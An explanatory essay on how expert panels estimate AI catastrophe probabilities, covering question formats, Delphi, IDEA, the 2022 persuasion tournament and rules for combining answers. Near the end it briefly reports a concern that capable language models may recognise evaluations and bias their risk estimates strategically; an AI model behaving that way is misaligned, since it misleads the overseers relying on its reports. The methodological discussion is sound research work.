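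The new answers were lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. Depending on which estimate a minister used, they could justify almost any safety budget or almost none.

Treating the lower number as what the public really believes would be a mistake. A 1 in 15 million chance over 78 years is equivalent to about one extinction every 1.2 billion years. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and humans face the added risk of nuclear weapons. The organisers also tried a version without the rarest examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger says those people could be badly miscalibrated, or they could just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they meant that extinction is as unlikely as anything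 on the list, the organisers' choice of examples determined their number.

The second form changed both the answer format and the examples beside it. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) helps to separate their effects. In its three experiments, people gave very different estimates for the same hazard depending on whether they had to complete "1 in x" or "x in 100,000". Seeing the probabilities of other risks didn't shrink that difference, but it tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events. Both changes therefore probably contributed to the fall, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

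### Whether experts are less affected

An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than it affected the public, because most of the experts already had views about these risks and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. This is plausible, but at the time of Karger's 2024 interview the institute had not yet tried the second form on either group.

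The evidence in its favour is indirect. Superforecasters do distinguish between probabilities below 1%. Their median probabilities of extinction were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. People who wrote 1% whenever they meant "unlikely" wouldn't have produced those numbers. But all three estimates came from one form, and a forecaster can rank risks sensibly while giving probabilities that are all ten times too high.

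Some evidence also suggests that the layout and wording of a question affect even experts' answers. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical specialists who had to mark probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with how little guidance the line gave them, and when they had to put several marks on the same line, they seemed to space them to look neat. AI researchers are sensitive to wording as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which lists framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys, cites a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues with a median date of 2047 for human-level AI. The survey defined this as machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When it asked about automating every *occupation*, the median was 2116.

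Even if the form of the question affected experts far less than it affected the public, the effect would still matter. If the second form divided the experts' answers by only ten, their 3% estimate for extinction caused by AI would become 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' estimate. LEAP's staff say they are building tests of framing into the panel.

### Other ways to ask

Asking for "1 in N" lets a panellist write 1 in 5,000 as easily as 1 in 50. But people don't treat equal fractions as equal. *1-in-X bias* reports five experiments with 975 adults on the tendency to see a risk of 1 in 12 as greater than one of 3 in 36. In *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson had people convert proportions below 1% between frequencies, decimals and displays of dots, and found several kinds of systematic error. If "1 in 100" feels larger than it is, a panellist who is only mildly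 worried may choose a larger N to compensate. This could explain part of the fall in the public survey.

A related format asks people to imagine a group and count the cases in it. The medical specialists found it very hard or even impossible to picture a hundred patients with a particular form of cancer of the oesophagus, because it is so rare in the Netherlands. A panellist forecasting the theft of model weights would have to picture a thousand versions of the next four years and count those in which the theft happens.

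Logarithmic scales give each tenfold difference in probability the same amount of space. *The Improbability Scale* proposes scoring an event with probability *p* as −log₁₀(*p*), so that a certain event scores 0 and each additional point means the event is ten times less likely. Rolling a seven with two dice scores 0.8, having one's birthday tomorrow scores 2.6, and winning the Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. LEAP's forecasts of 10% and 0.08% would score 1 and 3.1. But a panellist with no idea may still put her mark near the middle, which is about 1 in 32,000 on a line that runs from certainty to one in a billion. Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's post, suggested asking first for the order of magnitude (1 in 10 to 1 in 100, 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then for a number within that range. This avoids the unlabelled line, but the organiser still has to decide where the ranges stop.

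Comparisons with known risks can work well. During the interview Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The answer is around 1 in 50,000. Karger added that nobody knew whether this would help on average. Stings are also much easier to compare with lightning than either is with a theft by a foreign intelligence service. An organiser who uses comparisons should at least spread them over the whole scale, including some like the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five, so that the list doesn't bias people towards a tiny answer.

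A base rate is more directly relevant than a comparison because it measures how often similar events have happened. The Good Judgment Project gave a random subset of its forecasters an hour of training on base rates, cognitive biases and extrapolating trends. They did better than the others, but the improvement can't be attributed to base rates alone. For weight theft, the organiser would have to decide which base rate to show. Laplace's rule gave anything from 11% to 50% over four years, depending on when the record began, and a panellist who sees only one of those numbers will probably stay near it. The organiser could measure how far the base rates moved people by collecting a private answer first, then showing several base rates and asking again.

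Researchers can test all these formats on questions with known answers, such as the probability of dying from lightning or a falling fridge. In 2024 Karger described a large experiment of this kind, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate small probabilities, though he didn't know whether that would hold up. Accuracy on these questions also may not carry over to questions about AI. For now, an organiser can randomly assign half the panel to one format and half to another, and publish both medians.

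### Splitting an event into steps

A panellist can avoid tiny numbers by breaking the event into steps that are each fairly likely. For the theft of a leading American model's weights by 2030, she might give these answers, all invented:

- A foreign state makes a serious attempt: 0.9.
- If it tries, it gets into the systems that hold the weights: 0.3.
- If it gets in, it copies out the whole file before anyone stops it: 0.3.
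- If it has the file, the copy is one that it can load and run: 0.8.

The chance of all four is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 6.5%. The estimates for each step also show where panellists disagree. Two people who both say 6.5% could have opposite views about how hard spies are trying and how good the company's security is.

Errors in the individual estimates multiply. Suppose the right numbers were 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.53, so that she overstated each one by a factor of 1.5. No single error looks large, but the right product is 1.3%, and her 6.5% is too high by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about five. If each estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low by that factor, independently of the others, the errors would cancel completely three times in eight, and the product would be off by a factor of five only one time in eight. But the errors may well not be independent. Someone who underestimates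 the company's security will probably overstate the chances of both getting in and getting the file out.

Splitting can also make the answer too low. The estimate for each step has to be based on the earlier ones having happened, and this changes who the thief is likely to be. A state that has already got into the systems is probably more skilled than the average attacker, so its chance of copying the file should be higher. Adding steps also tends to lower the product, and a sceptic can nearly always think of another one. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%.

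Her chain also covers only one route. If an employee recruited by a foreign state has a 3% chance of supplying the weights and a public leak has a 2% chance, and the three routes are independent, the total rises to 11%. To catch omissions like these, the organiser can also ask for a direct estimate and show the panellist both numbers. If her direct estimate was 2%, she has to revise at least one of her estimates. Pinsent suggested similar prompts, which would show forecasters what their earlier answers implied and let them change those answers. The organiser should multiply the probabilities in each panellist's own chain, because a product of panel medians may match nobody's view.

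### How the harm threshold drives the number

LEAP's ninth survey asked about AI disasters of two very different sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these medians for its experts:

| Event | AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same catastrophe | Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
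| AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Not specified | – | 62% | – |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The median superforecaster gave the smaller event a 70% probability, and the median member of the public gave it 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if it happened at all, it had a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

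A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 16 million times as many as 50. Yet in the median forecasts, the catastrophe is only 12 times less likely than the smaller event by 2050 if progress is rapid, and 62 times less likely if it is slow. Each tenfold increase in deaths therefore cuts the probability by less than half. For wars between states, it has historically cut the probability by about two-thirds. The experts may think that the worst AI disasters have different causes from smaller accidents. Their probabilities for the catastrophe may also be too high, for the reasons that apply to any answer near zero. However, some panellists argued that smaller disasters would serve as warnings and lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

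The smaller event's two alternative thresholds, 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, are also far apart. US transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, 50 deaths are equivalent to about $650 million, less than a hundredth of $100 billion. A single airliner crash caused by AI would meet the definition. The 62% is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a $100 billion disaster, which could be much lower.

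Another expert study gave much higher probabilities of catastrophe than LEAP did. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems, compared with 1% by 2030 for LEAP's catastrophe under rapid progress. But the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". A million deaths is less than 1% of LEAP's threshold, and an outcome could qualify without killing anyone.

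The long list of risks may have raised the numbers too. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap a great deal, so the implied chance is lower, but it would be useful to ask the same experts directly whether they would accept anything close to 85%.

The XPT's median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The tournament also counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction, which would mean the death of 99.99994% of people. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Morris's post, suspected that many forecasters were thinking of losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave 800,000 to 80 million survivors. He proposed asking about several intermediate death tolls, so that forecasters would have to say how much less likely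 each one was than the last.

### Checking the dates against each other

Forecasts for several dates imply something about how the risk changes over time. If the yearly risk is a constant *r*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. LEAP's survey took place about four and a half years before the end of 2030, so a 1% chance by then requires a yearly risk of 0.22%. If that yearly risk continued, the chance would be about 5% by 2050 and 15% by 2100.

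| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress, panel medians | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Constant yearly risk of 0.22% | 1% | 5.3% | 15.3% |
| Slow progress, panel medians | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Constant yearly risk of 0.018% | 0.08% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Under rapid progress, the medians fit a constant yearly risk until 2050 and roughly half that risk afterwards. Someone with these beliefs might expect people either to have learned to control AI by 2050 or to have failed already. It is harder to explain why she would think a year before 2030 is as dangerous as a year between 2030 and 2050. In this scenario AI may not match the best humans until 2030, so the later years should be more dangerous. The medians may be 1%, 5% and 10% just because people tend to give round numbers.

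Under slow progress, the yearly risk would more than double after 2030, to about 0.05%, then return to about its original level after 2050. This pattern could reflect a belief about when AI becomes dangerous, but the 2030 figure is so small that asking the question in a different form might have changed it a lot.

Each figure is a separate median, however, so perhaps nobody on the panel holds this set of beliefs. In another invented example, one panellist gives 0.1%, 5% and 6% for the three dates, a second gives 1%, 2% and 10%, and a third gives 3%, 8% and 40%. The medians are 1%, 5% and 10%, as in LEAP's rapid scenario, but the first panellist puts most of the risk before 2050 and the other two put most of it after.

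The institute avoided this problem when it estimated how much of the total risk comes from AI. It divided each respondent's probability of an AI-related catastrophe by the same person's probability of a catastrophe from any cause, then took the median of these ratios. The median was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. An organiser could do the same with dates by calculating each panellist's yearly risk for each period before taking the median. The organiser could also ask panellists directly for the chance of a catastrophe between 2050 and 2100 if none has happened by 2050. Someone who gave 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 should answer about 5.3%. If she says 20%, she needs to revise one of her answers.

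## How panels deliberate: Delphi, IDEA and persuasion tournaments

Most organisers let panellists exchange information before they answer, because each may know something the others don't. If the question is about the theft of model weights, for example, a former intelligence officer may know how states recruit insiders, and an engineer may know how many people at an AI company can copy the weights.

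Discussion can also make the answers worse. Junior panellists may defer to a famous colleague. People tend to stay close to the first number they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. Panellists who value agreement may stop voicing doubts, a habit called groupthink. In the worst case, a panel of eleven provides no more information than its most confident member. Delphi, IDEA and persuasion tournaments are designed to avoid these problems, mainly by controlling when panellists see each other's answers and when they talk.

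### Delphi

In a Delphi study the panellists never meet:

1. Each panellist answers privately and gives reasons.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. Each panellist privately revises her answer or keeps it.
4. The organiser repeats the summary and revision for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop moving.

Anonymity guards against deference, because panelists don't know which answer came from the most eminent member. It also lets them change their minds without embarrassment. But the summary shows everyone the middle of the group's answers, and panelists can anchor on it.

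If the panellists who gave the five invented answers from earlier (0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 30%) each saw the median of 2% and moved halfway towards it just to avoid standing out, their answers would become 1.25%, 1.5%, 2%, 3.5% and 16%. The range would halve and the panel would look much more certain, although nobody had learned anything about the event. The seven experts in RAND's bomb study, whose answers also converged, may have learned from each other, drifted towards the middle, or both.

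This matters most when the organiser wants agreement. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a step adapted from Delphi "to reduce extreme variance" between people assessing the same AI system. Assessors are also asked to set out their evidence and disagree productively, which should help. But if the procedure pushes them towards agreement, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

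Delphi's other weakness is drop-out, since each round means more unpaid or poorly paid work for busy people. If the panellists who said 0.5% and 1% decide that the exercise is alarmist and leave, the median rises from 2% to 5% even though nobody has changed their estimate. An organiser can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed.

### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

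*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. Axios reported on the study, which covered a long list of risks. Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance.

The team invited 826 people from its own database and from other experts' referrals, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other panellists, about 109 people or 40% of the panel, came through professional networks or a public form on which experts could nominate themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may well be more worried than their peers.

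The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) finished all three. For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected over the next five years. In later rounds, they saw histograms of the group's answers and anonymous comments from other panellists. The feedback on severity also included an AI-written summary of the comments, so the choice of summariser somewhat influenced what panellists noticed.

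The definition of a catastrophic outcome included more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as well as damage that is harder to count, such as "authoritarian lock-in" or a total surveillance state. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot, partly because some estimates of existing yearly damage were already above that. The change left a gap between the "severe" level, which stops at $10 billion, and the catastrophic one, so a $50 billion loss fits neither.

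The panel's average probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI. The table lists the five risks with the highest expected severity. Its last column assumes "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards, which the team deliberately left vague.

| Risk | No new safeguards (95% interval) | Pragmatic safeguards |
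|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

These are averages of the panellists' probabilities, so they aren't directly comparable with LEAP's medians. The count of 18 is also uncertain. The interval for false information extends below 10%, and the team warns that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across that threshold. On the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team writes that the 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. In a footnote to the paper, it explains more carefully that the numbers summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

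Panellists rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of interpreting AI systems. This spares people from guessing outside their field, but specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. When all the experts could choose their three biggest concerns from the full list, the order changed, and overreliance on AI, which ranked twentieth by severity, came eighth. The two questions also differed in other ways, so specialists' worries can't be the whole explanation.

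The paper doesn't report how far answers moved between rounds, though the team has published its data. If the answers barely moved, it would be hard to know why, because the form pre-filled each panellist's earlier answers and only changing them took effort. At least the panel didn't reach false agreement about the worst outcomes, since experts still differed sharply at the end on how much probability to give them.

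### IDEA

The IDEA protocol adds a conversation to Delphi, but puts a private estimate on either side of it. The letters stand for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each panellist studies the question and background material, then makes a private estimate with reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The organiser shows everyone the estimates, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the differences.
3. **Estimate.** Each panellist privately makes a second estimate.
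4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the second estimates.

Panellists give their first estimates privately to avoid anchoring on whoever speaks first. Their final estimates are also private, so a panellist can disagree with the group without having to defend herself again. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence, and doesn't have to end in consensus.

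Conversation brings back some of the dangers that Delphi avoids. Panellists may recognise each other's voices and know who is senior, and a fluent speaker can be persuasive without being right. Conversation also limits the size of the panel, because 272 people can't have one discussion.

In IDEA, panellists usually give four answers for each quantity, in this order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. Considering both extremes before choosing a best guess is supposed to reduce overconfidence. Because panellists choose their own confidence levels, an analyst may then rescale every range to the same level. A simple method is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90 and divide by the stated confidence percentage, which gives a rough 90% range.

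Stretching a panellist's range to 90% confidence can fail for rare events. Suppose her best guess is 1% and she is 50% confident in a range of 0.2% to 5%. Multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/50, or 1.8, gives a range from −0.44% to 8.2%, but a probability can't be negative. Each end is also a factor of five from the best guess, so the analyst could instead raise that factor to the power of 1.8. This gives a factor of about 18 and a range from roughly 0.06% to 18%. Nothing the panellist said settles which method is right, so the organiser should show her the stretched range and ask whether she accepts it.

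### The workshop on a government-led AI project

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a 2025 workshop that used IDEA on a question with no close precedent. The organisers listed 82 possible participants and invited 26. Eleven attended, six of them professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The organisers asked the group to assume that someone in the United States builds the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold by the end of 2035, then to give the probability that a project led by the US government builds and acquires it.

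The organisers chose IDEA over Delphi because they thought Delphi would require a consensus, which they considered unrealistic on such a hard question. But Delphi doesn't require consensus, and Saeri and colleagues published their panel's whole spread of probabilities without requiring agreement on any of them. The more important difference in practice was that the workshop's participants could talk to each other.

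After some forecasting training, the participants entered private forecasts and reasons in an app, which then revealed everyone's entries under pseudonyms. The organisers showed them the record of 35 earlier American technologies only after this step. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious science and engineering projects, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 40% of the general-purpose technologies and 23% of the past AI developments. With equal weight on each category, an accompanying tool gave a 59% chance of a government-led project. The participants then discussed their disagreements aloud and made their final forecasts.

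Assuming the AI system arrives in the United States by 2035, the panel gave an average chance of 34% that a government-led project would build it. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%, a gap that may partly reflect where they had worked. Someone who accepts the 34% and thinks the system has a 60% chance (an invented figure) of arriving in the United States by 2035 would put the chance of a government-led project building it by then at 0.6 × 34%, or about 20%.

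The participants gave the most likely form, a government-led consortium, 14%, and a single private contractor 9%. They gave 4% each to a government laboratory and to nationalising a company midway, and 3% to legally compelling a company to do the work. Several thought the government would rather support private companies than run a project itself, or would act too slowly if the technology arrived within a few years. Others thought competition with China could push it to take charge.

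The discussion changed the forecasts little. The first and final answers to the main question had an R² of 0.9, where 1 would mean that a straight line through the first answers predicted the final ones perfectly. R² would also be 1 if everyone had added ten percentage points, so it can't show on its own that the forecasts barely moved, but the organisers also found that the changes were small on average. Eight of the eleven said the historical record had led them to raise their main forecast. They evidently gave it limited weight, since the panel finished far below the tool's 59%.

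The workshop also did not make participants more certain. They gave ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer of a perfectly rational, fully informed forecaster. The average width went from 48.9 percentage points to 50.1. Among the two participants with the lowest final forecasts, one range went from 2–16% to 0–35% and the other from 0–25% to 1–40%. These two seem to have learned that the question was harder than they had thought, which the average alone does not show.

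The clearest benefit was catching a misunderstanding. Another question was whether the military or intelligence agencies would control the project if the government led it. Several participants at first overlooked that condition, which made their early answers invalid. An ordinary one-round survey would have counted those answers.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

A persuasion tournament gives people who disagree months to change each other's minds, and rewards them for trying. The XPT ran from June to October 2022, ending before the release of ChatGPT. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, and it went through four stages:

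1. Participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, debated and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers combined teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other.
4. Each team read another team's written case, and participants made their final forecasts.

Mixing the teams guards against groupthink, because an assumption that every expert shares may seem odd to a superforecaster. The incentives are meant to stop people from withholding their best arguments or politely agreeing to differ. But debate can harden people's views, particularly after they have defended a position within a like-minded team, and rewarding persuasion may favour good advocates over good forecasters. A tournament lasting months also takes much more of participants' time than a three-hour workshop, so drop-out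 is a serious risk.

These were the two groups' median probabilities for AI:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and nearly six times for the catastrophe. Writers who quote the tournament can easily lose this difference. Saeri and colleagues, for example, write that its forecasters estimated "roughly a 3% chance" of extinction from AI, but that was the median for the experts alone.

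Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, in four months of debate, neither superforecasters nor experts materially moved the other group's forecasts. This is surprising if participants regarded each other as equally good judges, because the other side's forecast would then itself be evidence. A superforecaster at 0.38% who gave the experts' 3% equal weight might multiply her odds by about 2.8, and an expert who did the same might divide his by that amount. Both would end up at about 1.1%, even if neither had heard a new argument.

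Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. This bias may be stronger in long-run forecasts, because forecasters are less likely to have to face their mistakes about 2100 than about next year. In support, the researchers found that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Those participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

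The first finding also has an innocent explanation. Someone who believes that the AI systems of the next few years will be fairly safe and later ones very dangerous should make extreme forecasts only for the long run. Overestimating other people's forecasts is harder to explain this way. It suggests that these participants found their own view so natural that they expected others to share it more than they did, even though they had ample opportunity to learn what others thought.

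Each side may also have had reasons to discount the other. A superforecaster could think that people become experts on AI risk because they are already worried about it, so their agreement is weak evidence. An expert could reply that a good record of forecasting elections and wars over a year or so is little evidence of skill at forecasting a new technology over eighty years. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a workshop of 22 specialists who similarly weren't sure that superforecasters' skill would carry over to highly technical questions about AI. If participants thought this way, they could have kept disagreeing without either side being careless.

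Many participants had probably also heard the main arguments before the tournament, in which case the debate gave them little new evidence. That might explain why the three-hour workshop and the four-month tournament both changed so little. These explanations are compatible, and how much each contributed can't be determined from the tournament's design. Some of its short-run questions have since resolved, so the two groups' accuracy can be checked on those, but not on their forecasts for 2100.

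Wording is a less likely cause of the remaining gap. A misread condition came to light in one afternoon at the workshop, so four months should have been enough to find most such errors. Another round of discussion is therefore unlikely to produce a single number that both groups accept, and a minister who relies on one group's estimate needs to justify choosing that group.

### Using IDEA to fill in a risk model

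Some analysts ask panels to estimate the inputs to a model instead of asking them directly about a catastrophe. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do this for cyberattacks that use AI. Their model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack.

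Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year (all numbers here are invented). An attack has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 50%, so 10% of attempts succeed. If each success does $200,000 of damage, the expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.1 × $200,000, or $20 million a year. Now suppose AI lets each group make fifteen attempts a year and raises the middle step's success rate to 60%. Together, these two modest changes more than double the expected damage, to $45 million a year.

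To estimate such changes, the organisers link each input to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems. They show experts a task and ask them to imagine that it is the hardest one a language model can solve more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimate, for instance, how often a criminal group with that model would succeed in writing the malware it needs. The organisers repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty and use the answers to draw a curve relating benchmark results to the input. When a new model comes out, analysts can read its estimated effect off the curve without reconvening the panel.

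The experts answer IDEA's four questions for every point on the curve. They see each other's results, discuss them and answer again. The analysts then turn the experts' ranges into probability distributions and run the model many times with values drawn from those distributions, so the result is a range of possible damage.

This takes a lot of expert time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes an IDEA study with a convenience sample of nine cybersecurity experts. One of its models, about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, had ten inputs and five tasks for each. Every expert therefore had to make 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, or 200 numbers in the first round at four numbers per estimate.

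A group can't properly discuss 50 estimates, so Murray and colleagues focus the discussion on emerging trends and the inputs with the most disagreement. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it may miss mistakes that the experts share. If all nine experts wrongly believe that companies notice most intrusions, their answers will be close together and the facilitator may have no reason to ask about them.

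The same team tested whether an expert would notice bad inputs. They gave a cybersecurity specialist a scenario with twelve probabilities and warned him that some might be false. They had falsified three, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works, at least for cyber risks, but they tested only one expert, whom they had warned.

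His replies also hint at anchoring. For one step, the team had replaced its original estimate of 50% with a false figure of 85%. He called this "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. For another step, which the team had raised from 70% to 90%, he said only that the estimates felt a little high. His own estimates may simply have been higher than the team's. Asking him for them first, as IDEA does, would have made it possible to tell whether the false figures influenced him.

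### Language models as simulated experts

Few people know a field such as malware or virology well and also understand what AI systems can do in it. Jackson and colleagues' workshop considered whether language models could stand in for these experts. There was strong interest in testing the idea, both because of this shortage and because experts in general are scarce and expensive to consult, but some participants worried that the approach was new and had little evidence behind it.

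Murray and colleagues have already run a simulated Delphi with language models alongside their human one. They instruct a model to analyse the benchmark task, set a lowest and highest plausible success rate, weigh the arguments, criticise its own estimate, and then give a final probability with a range, a confidence level and reasons. People follow nearly the same steps in IDEA. A model can produce all 50 estimates without fatigue, and can repeat them the next day when a new benchmark comes out.

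Jackson and colleagues cite promising studies in which simulated experts' estimates correlated strongly with those of human experts or with known answers. Correlation is useful for ranking risks but doesn't show that the probabilities are right. Human experts also disagree about AI risk, so simulated estimates that match one group may not match another. In the research that Jackson and colleagues review, language models favoured situations that were well represented in their training data, and different models gave inconsistent answers.

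Simulated experts who agree after three rounds of deliberation may also just be repeating a shared error. An organiser can tell one copy of a model to act as a malware analyst and another as a former spy, and there is some evidence that such roles improve the answers, but both copies learned from the same data. Anonymity, which protects human panellists from each other's influence, doesn't remove errors that the copies already share. Using models from several developers should help a little, though these also learn from much of the same text.

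Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, and that their estimates could then become biased, perhaps strategically. Policymakers may distrust the results even where the models forecast as well as people. Jackson and colleagues therefore favour combining automated estimates with human oversight. One way would be to have language models produce first estimates for all 50 points, and have human experts privately answer a random ten before seeing any of the models' estimates. The difference between the two sets of answers would show how far to trust the models' other forty estimates.

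## How many answers become one number: the median and its rivals

Panellists usually still disagree after a discussion, as they did in the workshop and the XPT, so an organiser who wants a single number has to choose a rule for combining their estimates. For a rare event, that choice can make the published probability several times higher or lower.

Suppose five panellists put the chance that a foreign state will steal a leading model's weights by the end of 2030 at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. (The panels in this section's examples are invented.) The table applies four common rules to their answers. In the formulas, *n* is the number of panellists and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are their answers, from lowest to highest.

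| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle answer, or the average of the two middle ones if *n* is even | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | *O*/(1 + *O*), where *O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*) and each *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*) | 1.6% |
| Trimmed mean | (*p*ₖ₊₁ + … + *p*ₙ₋ₖ)/(*n* − 2*k*), which leaves out the *k* lowest and *k* highest answers (here *k* = 1) | 2.2% |
| Mean | (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n* | 7.3% |

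The geometric mean of odds takes the most work to calculate. The five answers correspond to odds of about 0.001, 0.005, 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.4286. Their product is about 1.15 × 10⁻⁹, and its fifth root is 0.0163. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.0163/1.0163, or 1.6%.

Suppose a theft would do £10 billion of damage and the minister can prevent it with a £300 million programme. The programme is worth buying if the chance of a theft is above 3%. The mean is well above 3% and the other three results are below it, so the minister's decision depends on the rule used to combine the answers, which the organiser may have chosen out of habit.

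### What the median protects against and what it hides

The median's main advantage is that one wild answer can't drag it far. Here is what happens to each result when a single panellist becomes more extreme:

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer becomes 90% | Lowest answer becomes 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
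| Mean | 7.3% | 19.3% | 7.3% |

If the panellist who wrote 30% had meant to type 3%, correcting the mistake would cut the mean to 1.9% and leave the median at 1%. A panellist can move the median only by crossing to the other side of it. Even then, the median moves no further than the next answer, which may be far away on a small panel. If the panellist at 0.1% changed her answer to 10%, the median would rise from 1% to 5%.

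The median also does fairly well on questions with known outcomes. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it was slightly more accurate than the mean and slightly less accurate than the geometric mean of odds. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. On the 69 geopolitical questions in that dataset, the geometric mean of odds again beat both the median and the mean. But over a third of the Metaculus questions resolved yes, and forecasts there ran from 1% to 99%, so the Metaculus results are little help in choosing a rule for answers like 0.1%.

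For rare events, a serious weakness of the median is that it doesn't depend on how worried the most worried panellists are. If the two highest answers on the invented panel were 50% and 90% instead of 5% and 30%, the median would still be 1%. That would be a bad summary if those two panellists were the only ones who had seen intelligence about a planned theft.

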